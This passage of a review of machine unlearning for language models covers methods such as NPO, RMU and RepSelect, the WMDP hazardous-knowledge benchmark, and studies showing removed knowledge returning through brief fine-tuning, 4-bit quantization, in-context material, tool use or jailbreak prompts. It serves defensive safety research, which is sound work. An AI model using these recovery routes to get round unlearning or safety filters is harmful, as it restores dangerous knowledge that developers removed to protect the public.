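The setting $\beta$ determines how soon the push fades. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight at a probability of 0.002 is still 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Small values of $\beta$ can still work because a long answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 50 tokens becomes 40% as probable as before, the whole answer becomes about $10^{20}$ times less probable, and the weight falls to 0.02 even with $\beta = 0.1$. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves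 the model's parameters away from their original values in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

On TOFU's 10% task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that made the model forget meaningfully while keeping most of its usefulness. After the researchers adjusted the weighting, the method could make the model forget up to 90% of the authors. The model typically replaced the true answers with fluent false ones. The retain loss also improved forgetting up to a point, perhaps because it preserved the normal form of an answer while NPO removed the facts.

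NPO compares each text's current probability with its original one, so how strongly it lowers that probability depends on the text's length and how well the model had learned it. A later variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison and corrects for length. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, add a stopping rule that ends training when few of the forgotten tokens are still much more probable than the model's best alternatives. They prove that if the forgotten token has a probability of at most $\rho$ at a share $1-\alpha$ of the $T$ positions in a text, the model will reproduce the whole text with probability at most $\rho^{\lceil(1-\alpha)T\rceil}$. For 50 tokens, with $\rho = 0.5$ at 90% of positions, that is less than one in ten trillion.

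This guarantee covers only the exact wording. That may be enough for a copyrighted page, but not for instructions on making a weapon, because someone could follow a paraphrase instead.

### A test for hazardous knowledge

Removing facts about invented authors is also a poor stand-in for removing weapons knowledge, because the researchers know exactly which sentences taught the model about those authors. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests the harder case. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down as 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

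The benchmark tests for dangerous knowledge indirectly, because a public test of the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or is one component of it. For example, designing a new virus would first require understanding research on making existing pathogens more transmissible. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any questions it considered sensitive.

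To check the proxy, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. A model's accuracy was similar on these and the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public questions track more sensitive facts, but both tests are multiple choice, and neither measures whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work. Li and colleagues accept that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts, but they think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help.

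### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues also proposed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which appeared at about the same time as NPO. RMU disrupts the model's internal processing of a whole subject rather than lowering the probability of particular sentences. It therefore needs only a sample of text on that subject and none of the test questions.

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, a layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU picks one layer and a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training. The forget loss pulls the activations on hazardous text towards a stretched copy of this vector:

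$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activations of the model under training at token $t$, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $c$ sets the length of the target. The retain loss keeps activations on harmless text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model:

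$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. A larger $\alpha$ better protects general ability but leaves more hazardous knowledge in place, because the model uses many of the same weights for both.

RMU seems to work because the later layers cannot process the oversized activations properly. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found that $c$ must exceed the normal length of the activations on the forget text. Its Adaptive RMU sets the target as a multiple of that length, which avoids a separate search for $c$ at every layer.

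Li and colleagues used biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub as forget sets, and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The table gives their results for three open models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school and professional subjects, and MT-Bench measures conversation quality. LLMU is an earlier method based on gradient ascent.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
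|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B after LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B after RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

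LLMU ruined Zephyr as a conversational model and barely reduced its hazardous knowledge. RMU brought the hazardous scores close to guessing and lowered the MMLU score by one or two points. But a serious loss in one subject barely changes an average over 57 subjects. If a typical subject fell by 35 points, the average would fall by only about 0.6. Li and colleagues found losses of this kind in virology and computer security, where RMU had also removed introductory knowledge. The Wikipedia text used in training didn't show which parts of these subjects to keep. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and cybersecurity texts for this purpose, but RMU worked less well with a retain set so similar to the forget set, apparently because the model relearned from it what it was supposed to forget.

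### More selective methods

Much of the later work tries to make the edit more precise. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU's random direction ignores what the activations represent. Its method changes only the dimensions that matter most for the forget text.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) examined why removing knowledge from a model also damages its other abilities. The study split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology text into directions, ranked by how much the activations varied along each. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text. They corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA" and to common words such as "the". Specialised content, such as the name of a particular virus strain, appeared in lower-ranked directions. Both NPO and RMU concentrated their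 changes in the top directions, which hazardous and harmless text share.

RepSelect weakens the part of each update that lies along these shared directions. By default it scales down the 512 strongest in inverse proportion to their strength, so a direction ten times as strong as the weakest of them keeps a tenth of its share of the update. To compare methods at equal damage, each one ran until the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by a fixed small amount. Under this limit, NPO and RMU hardly reduced Llama's probability of giving the hazardous biology answers, while RepSelect reduced it substantially and kept MMLU within one or two percent of the original. These results don't contradict RMU's 2024 scores, which came from other models and had no such limit, but they suggest that RMU's forgetting depended on more disruption than its MMLU scores showed.

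Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, impose the restriction mathematically. They collect the model's activations on the retain set and find the directions that are hardly used in those activations. They then allow changes only along those directions, which caps how far the activations on the retain set can move. A formula gives the best update within this space, without the many small steps of ordinary training. The method outperformed existing ones on both TOFU and WMDP. But it stores the change in adapters, and removing them restores the original model, so this design offers little protection once someone has downloaded the weights.

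*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and redirects activations while the model is running. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. RMU, which changes the weights, had lowered the WMDP score to 28.2% on the same model. Because a method that removes nothing from the weights can match one that changes them, a low WMDP score cannot show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Researchers need other tests for that, such as whether the knowledge returns after further training.

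### Specifying what to keep

All these methods need examples of what to forget, and nobody can list every harmful request. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) instead has the developer specify only what the model should keep, such as medicine, and training removes as much as possible of everything else.

The forget set consists of text that the model generates itself, on the theory that its own output reflects what it knows. The forget loss is

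$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)] = \text{KL}[p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_u] - T\log V,$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution over texts, $p_u$ is a uniform distribution, $T$ is the length of the text and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and the last term is constant for texts of a given length. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the model towards treating every possible next token as equally likely. At the same time, ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions and answers preserves that subject, and a weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims. When the model's predictions for a request are close enough to uniform, the software returns a fixed refusal in place of gibberish.

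Sasaki and colleagues tested this on four small open models, using harmful questions wrapped in 20 kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The original OLMo-2-7B gave harmful answers to 29% of one set. The figure was 42% after conventional unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples combined with the same medical training, and 0.3% after Exclusive Unlearning. Their explanation is that a jailbreak makes a harmful request look more like an ordinary one inside the model. Conventional unlearning leaves the region of ordinary requests intact, while Exclusive Unlearning removes most of that region too.

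The model's accuracy on medical exams fell only from 51% to 48%. Its scores fell much further outside medicine, from 71% to 0.4% on school mathematics problems and from 44% to 23% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing. The researchers therefore recommend the method only for specialised products. Even then, the removal can be largely undone, as fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions brought the rate of successful attacks back to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

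The main experiments did not use WMDP, so they do not show how a medical model would handle dangerous biology. The typical harmful question in the test was far from medicine in the model's internal representation, which made it easy to exclude. Some harmless questions about biology and health were not excluded because they were close to medicine. A question about altering a pathogen might get through for the same reason.

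### Dual use and the choice of forget set

Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it also serves harmless purposes. A virologist needs to know how viruses spread, and people who defend computer systems study attackers' techniques. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general biology, expert-level knowledge that comes close to weapons work, and the knowledge to build a weapon. They want to keep the first and remove the second, in the hope that the model then also lacks the third. Because most of the legitimate research happens at the expert level, they chose mainly offensive topics and avoided defensive ones such as biosafety procedures. They didn't attempt unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

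Even specialists disagree about individual items. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters went through 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them not dangerous. This changes what a good score looks like. Gemma 2 9B began at 58%. If unlearning reduced it to guessing on the 108 dangerous questions and left its accuracy on the harmless ones at 58%, it would score

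$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%.$$

If the model knew every harmless answer, it would score 37%, which is what the method in that paper achieved. A score of 25% may therefore mean that the model has also lost harmless knowledge, while a score of 37% could be ideal or could mean that some hazardous knowledge remains.

A forget set can also be too narrow. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient collection may omit other records from which the model learned the same thing. Adding more documents includes more of these records, but also more harmless material. A virology paper contains a good deal of ordinary virology, so a forget set made of whole papers is likely to damage the model's knowledge of ordinary virology too.

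More selective methods reduce this damage, but they don't determine where to draw the line between knowledge to remove and knowledge to keep. In Wang and colleagues' method, no permitted update can change the activations on the forget text if those activations lie entirely in directions that the retain text uses. The developer then has to accept some damage to the model's knowledge of the retained subject or leave the hazardous knowledge in place.

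### Use in released models

To address dual use, Li and colleagues propose offering two versions of a model. Ordinary users would get the unlearned version, while approved virologists and security professionals could use the original under strict conditions. OpenAI had set some precedent for such access by giving testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. The company would have to verify its customers' identities and intentions. It would also still hold a complete copy of the dangerous knowledge, which someone could steal.

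In 2024 Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as a step that providers could add before offering a model to the public, with training to refuse harmful requests as the primary safeguard. The research on unlearning does not establish how many companies have adopted this proposal. The experiments with Zephyr, Llama and OLMo show what researchers can do to an open model after its release, but not what its developer did beforehand. A company could also use unlearning without announcing it. If a commercial model fails to answer a question about a pathogen, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the cause is unlearning, refusal training, an output filter or training data that lacked the relevant documents.

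## Does the removed knowledge stay removed?

Removed knowledge usually does not stay removed. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly brought back most of the knowledge that an unlearning method seemed to have removed, often without teaching the model anything about the subject. They train the unlearned model a little further, compress its weights, or add information to its context. When a change that did not supply the knowledge brings it back, the weights must still have held it. Some methods from 2026 resist further training much better, but few have been tested in all three ways.

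### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forget set shows how fast the knowledge returns, but that speed is hard to interpret because the training data contain the answers. A model that recovers after 50 steps may have retained the facts or learned them again, and nobody knows how many steps it should take to learn them from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

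They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, nobody can work it out from the finished weights. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the weights before unlearning, $U$ is the unlearning procedure, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

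Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that do not help to predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. Then they split the facts at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$, retrain the model on $T$, and test it on $V$. Any improvement on $V$ cannot come from the facts in $T$. If unlearning only suppressed the answers, retraining on $T$ also restores the answers to $V$, because both groups were unlearned in the same way. Accuracy on $V$ stays at chance if unlearning removed the facts.

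Deeb and Roger applied this test mainly to Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. They tried gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU (which scrambles the model's activations on the forget text), and training on wrong answers. The facts were historical dates, exam questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out, all of which the model had picked up in its original training. They scored each method by its recovery rate:

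$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The rate was at least 88% for every method that kept at least 95% of the model's accuracy on the retain set. Perfect removal would not bring the rate to zero, because guessing still scores 25%. If the original model scored 65%, the rate would be about 38%. Retraining still brought the dates back when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, so the need to protect other knowledge does not explain the failure.

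The results were different for facts that the researchers had added themselves. They fine-tuned the model on random birthdays for invented people, then applied unlearning methods to remove the birthdays. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% accuracy after the same retraining. So recently added facts seem easier to remove than facts from the original training. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which also use fine-tuning to add facts about invented authors, probably make unlearning look more durable than it is.

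The test can prove that a model retained facts after unlearning, but failing to recover them does not prove that they are gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on $T$ might not recover $V$. Deeb and Roger tried to create a hard case by training a model to withhold some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the withheld birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test also does not work for a skill such as programming, which cannot be divided into independent facts.

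*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that a little retraining can bring back removed knowledge. Unlearning with RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which contained none of the hazardous knowledge, raised it to 61.6%. The same fine-tuning raised the score of an NPO model to 52.7% and that of a model with ordinary refusal training to 57.0%. NPO was slightly more durable than refusal training on this test, and RMU was less durable.

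Resistance to retraining can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points on WMDP, and the Adaptive RMU version regained 30. Some of the others regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general behavior.

### Harmless data with a familiar sentence pattern

Companies often fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, so removed knowledge could also return by accident. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) linked this to overlap in subject matter between the fine-tuning text and the removed knowledge. In its experiments, descriptions of Harry Potter revived unlearned Harry Potter trivia better than general text about wizards did, and meaningless filler text was the least effective.

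In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that these comparisons had given some datasets more training steps than others. When they equalised the steps and counted each model's best result, most of the difference disappeared. Even training on the "lorem ipsum" filler text brought back about as much Harry Potter trivia as training on the descriptions of Harry Potter.

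They suspected that sentence structure mattered more, and tested this on TOFU. They made a model forget ten invented authors, then tried to bring back the authors' full names by training it on one of two harmless datasets. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first dataset never brought back the names, even though it contained them, while the second brought them back within a few steps.

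Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword (the name). They tracked the ratio

$$\frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}},$$

where each $L$ is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to tokens of that type. The ratio kept rising during unlearning, which means that the method was mainly suppressing the template. This makes sense because the template recurs in example after example, while each name is different. Once harmless data in the same format restores the template, the name follows.

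Their remedy is to have another model paraphrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning begins. This lowered the average similarity between the forget set and the harmless questions from 0.45 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical strings. Retraining soon brought the names back when the model had unlearned the original forget set, but not when it had unlearned the paraphrased set with 50 steps of gradient ascent. The model also scored higher on the authors it was meant to retain, 0.31 instead of 0.16, although both scores are low.

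This is convincing for TOFU, where the researchers inserted the knowledge and the questions follow rigid patterns. It is less convincing for weapons knowledge, which a model learns from papers and web pages with no common template. On WMDP, the three *BLUR* datasets were about equally similar to the target answers, with scores between 0.18 and 0.22. The finding still matters for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because they can screen training data for dangerous subjects but can hardly refuse it for having a familiar sentence structure.

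### Edits that retraining does not reverse

Another explanation for relearning concerns where in the model the edit is made. As Sondej and colleagues observed in their work on RepSelect, NPO and RMU concentrate their changes in directions of activation that hazardous and harmless text share. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, argue that these are also the directions that retraining restores first. In Llama-3.1-8B, retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions, where activations vary most, but much less along the minor ones. A simplified mathematical model of training gives

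$$\text{share reversed along direction } k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, $T_r$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss, a method they call minor component unlearning (MCU). They also combine it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining in Deeb and Roger's test. The base method, MLP Breaking, pushes the MLP layers' outputs away from their original values.

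| Method | Cybersecurity, before → after | Biology, before → after | Historical dates, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The original model scored 57.6%, 64.0% and 68.4% on the three subjects. MCU alone did little, and most of the improvement came from CIR. With both, the biology score after retraining was barely above guessing, while MMLU fell by less than one point. The combination worked less well when added to RMU, where retraining brought the cybersecurity score back up to 43.3%. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether compression undoes their edits.

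RepSelect also steers its changes away from the dominant directions. To see why its edits might last, Sondej and colleagues compared the weight changes made by unlearning with those made by an attacker who fine-tunes on hazardous text. Among the directions they analysed, the top 50 accounted for 34% of the attacker's change. They accounted for 33% to 41% of the change made by existing unlearning methods and about 6% of the change made by RepSelect, so the attacker's training largely misses what RepSelect changed.

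The tests of RepSelect covered three models and five datasets, with ten passes of retraining on related material. In every combination, RepSelect lowered the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival did. These ratios are large partly because the rivals achieved little within the strict limit on damage to the model. For hazardous biology on Llama, the probability of the answer was 1.7% after RepSelect and rose to 3.3% after retraining. An attacker who knew the method and targeted its changes reached only 2.3%.

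Harmful tendencies were harder to remove. For responses that encouraged cruelty to animals, retraining raised the probability from 12.8% to 17.8%, about 13% below the level without unlearning. That difference applies to each token, so it adds up over a long response, but the tendency was far from erased. Another method, from *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), limited recovery after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning on a smaller Llama model, but slightly reduced the model's general ability.

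### Compression brings knowledge back

People often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantization does this by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. For a block of weights $\mathbf{w}$ stored with $N$ bits each,

$$Q(\mathbf{w}) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|\mathbf{w}|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8 and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.32 to 0.33. With 4 bits, the rounding step $\Delta$ is 0.1, so both values round to 0.3 and the edit disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625, so they round to different values. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives this as the reason 4-bit compression can undo unlearning while 8-bit compression often doesn't.

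Compressing a model can bring back knowledge it seemed to have unlearned. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to unlearn BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With methods designed to preserve general ability, the models still showed an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit compression. In one case the figure rose from 13% to 89%. Compression rounds the weights and adds no information about these texts, so this is clear evidence that the weights still contained the knowledge after unlearning.

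This happens because developers use a small learning rate and a retain loss to protect the model's other abilities. Both keep the weights close to their original values, and rounding then erases the difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried larger changes, limited to the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. This reduced the problem, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

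Later methods do better on some tests. Di Gennaro and colleagues applied their unlearning method to the same kind of news and book data, then compressed the model to 4 bits. Compression raised two of the model's four memorisation scores, by about 5 and 9 points. Even then, all four were at most about a point above the scores of a model retrained without the forget set. But for hazardous knowledge, *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods still failed under 4-bit compression.

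### Erased answers that survive in the reasoning

A reasoning model can reveal removed knowledge in its reasoning before it reaches an answer. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion weights. Its accuracy on WMDP fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, but 19.7% of its reasoning traces still contained relevant facts, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one, as judged by another language model. For a model with 14 billion weights, the figure was 31.2%. Forcing the models to start with an empty trace reduced these figures by only one to four percentage points.

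Their method, R²MU, adds two terms to the RMU loss. For each text in the forget set, they split the text into $N$ pieces and have the model write a reasoning trace $r_i$ about each piece. One new term then scrambles the activations on those traces, just as RMU scrambles them on the text itself:

$$L_{\text{unthink}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert M_\theta(r_i) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

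$M_\theta$ is the activations of the model under training and $c\,\mathbf{u}$ is the same stretched random vector as in RMU. The other term protects reasoning in general by keeping the activations on worked mathematics solutions close to those of the original model $M_{\theta_0}$:

$$L_{\text{CoT}} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D_{\text{CoT}}}\left[\lVert M_\theta(r) - M_{\theta_0}(r)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training minimises $L_{\text{RMU}} + \alpha L_{\text{unthink}} + \beta L_{\text{CoT}}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the new terms.

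R²MU cut the share of leaking traces from 19.7% to 1.0% on the smaller model and from 31.2% to zero on the larger one. Final-answer accuracy stayed close to RMU's. After unlearning, the smaller model solved 84.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 86.0% before, but it solved none without the mathematics term. The smaller model's MMLU score fell from 53% to 46%, about as much as under RMU.

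The judge counted a trace full of irrelevant content as a success, so a model that wrote nonsense would have passed. Models may in fact be doing this, since *REDaCT* (2026) tested reasoning-aware unlearning of this kind and found that the model's reasoning collapsed on 95% to 100% of questions about the forget set. An attacker learns nothing from such a trace, but an auditor also can't use it to find out what the model was doing with a dangerous question.

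Wang, Fan and colleagues did not test whether further training reverses the effect. Their method extends RMU, which Łucki and colleagues largely undid by training on ten examples, so it may well have the same weakness.

### Supplying the knowledge in context

All these failures are failures of imperfect unlearning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that perfect unlearning would not be enough either, because a language model can learn from its context. They illustrate this with animals. Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers, and removes every trace of the concept. The model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, for example to recognise a zebra as big, striped and galloping. A user can then describe a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned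 one and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material, a suitable prompt gives

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}).$$

Removing "big" and "striped" as well would stop this, but the model would also lose its knowledge of zebras. School chemistry and dangerous chemistry overlap in the same way. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They acknowledge that a user can get around filters by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. Their argument covers only dangerous and otherwise forbidden content, not privacy.

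The argument is sound for a model that reasons well from what it reads, but Shumailov and colleagues offer examples and no experiments. It also requires someone who can already describe the forbidden concept to the model, and that person gains only what the model can add to the description. For a complicated weapon, that might be a great deal or very little.

They also claim that no unlearning method can remove knowledge better than never having trained on it, so approximate methods can only be worse. This does not follow for every method. RMU disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, including text in the context, so an RMU model may be unable to use a hazardous document it is given. A model that had never seen the subject would not have this limitation. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports that existing unlearning methods can stop a model from using forgotten knowledge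 even when a user legitimately provides it, and treats this as an unwanted side effect. When the aim is to prevent weapons work, the side effect is useful as long as nobody reverses the edit.

Context can also bring back removed knowledge without stating it. Sondej and colleagues placed five related questions and answers before each WMDP biology question. After NPO, Llama answered 51.1% correctly, almost the same as the original model's 51.7%. It answered 29.4% correctly after RMU and 0.1% after RepSelect. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that a forgotten fact was often easier to recover with a question that links several facts than with a direct question.

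### What unlearning still prevents when a model can search

An agent with web access can look up the knowledge that was removed. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), the unlearning method NPO lowered a model's scores on the forget set when it answered without tools, but with tools the same model scored close to an agent built on the original model. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) found that persistent memory also restores access to the forgotten knowledge, so editing the weights but not the agent's notes removes only one copy. One proposed remedy is to train the agent not to look for the forgotten material, but this again suppresses the knowledge instead of removing it.

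When a model can search the web, unlearning is most useful for information that isn't there. If a company trained the model on a confidential document, or on a personal page that its owner has since taken down, the model can't recover the unlearned information by searching. The same is true of a private address, as long as no copy survives in the agent's memory or on another site.

Suppressing knowledge also reduces accidental disclosure. For example, a model asked to write a sample letter might include a real person's phone number from its training data. Suppression is enough in this case because the user isn't trying to recover the number. Deeb and Roger therefore treat ordinary use as a separate threat, for which asking the model directly is a reasonable test.

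The benefit of unlearning dangerous knowledge that anyone can find online depends on who runs the model. On a company's own servers, an unlearned model has to search for a fact it could otherwise have recalled. The search, unlike recall, leaves a record and gives the company a chance to block or investigate the request. Unlearning then makes filters and monitoring more effective but does little without them.

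Someone who has downloaded the weights faces no such checks. They can retrain the model, compress it, or give it a library of relevant papers. Methods such as RepSelect may stop retraining from working, and so force the attacker to find good sources. How much protection this gives depends on whether a model given papers on a subject can help as much as one trained on it. The experiments with searching agents scored answers to questions and did not test whether the agents could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

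## Can a model be built so that dangerous knowledge is absent or easy to take out?

Unlearning starts from a finished model, where the unwanted knowledge is already mixed with everything else. Developers can also plan ahead by leaving dangerous text out of the training data, confining what the model learns from that text to weights they can later delete, training a fresh model to copy only the safe behaviour of an older one, or keeping facts in a database outside the weights. Researchers have tested most of these designs only on models far smaller than commercial ones.

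### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model has never read about a subject, it has no knowledge of it for further training to revive, so an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this gives. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to the biology questions in WMDP.

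A filter for that much text has to use little computing, so this one worked in two steps. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 biology documents, and a simple program searched every training document for them. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier then scored the rest and rejected those that looked hazardous. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase.

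O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version, and filtering did not noticeably reduce their knowledge of other subjects.

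The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text.

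Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the information in context. They wrote 1,000 questions that a layperson could answer only with the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. Their questions only required finding a fact in a short text, so, like the tests of searching agents, they don't settle how much a model would add.

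Filtering also commits the developer early. The developer would have to train the model again to remove anything the filter missed, or to make a knowledgeable version for approved virologists. For trusted users, O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a model to a restricted library, which it could learn from in context.

### Ten shards and one deletion

Before training, a developer can filter out only the data it already knows it should remove, but requests to erase someone's data usually come after training. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a training method designed for such requests.

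Suppose a company has a million customer records. It divides them into ten shards of 100,000 and trains a separate model on each. It classifies a new customer by majority vote of the ten models. When someone whose record is in shard 7 asks for erasure, the company deletes the record and retrains model 7 on the remaining 99,999. The other nine models weren't trained on that record, so they don't need retraining. This is exact unlearning with about a tenth of the computation needed to retrain everything. The company can reduce the computation further by training each model on its shard one slice at a time and saving a copy of the weights before each slice. If the record was in the fourth of five slices, retraining starts from the copy saved before that slice.

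The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If $k$ requests fall at random on $S$ shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k.$$

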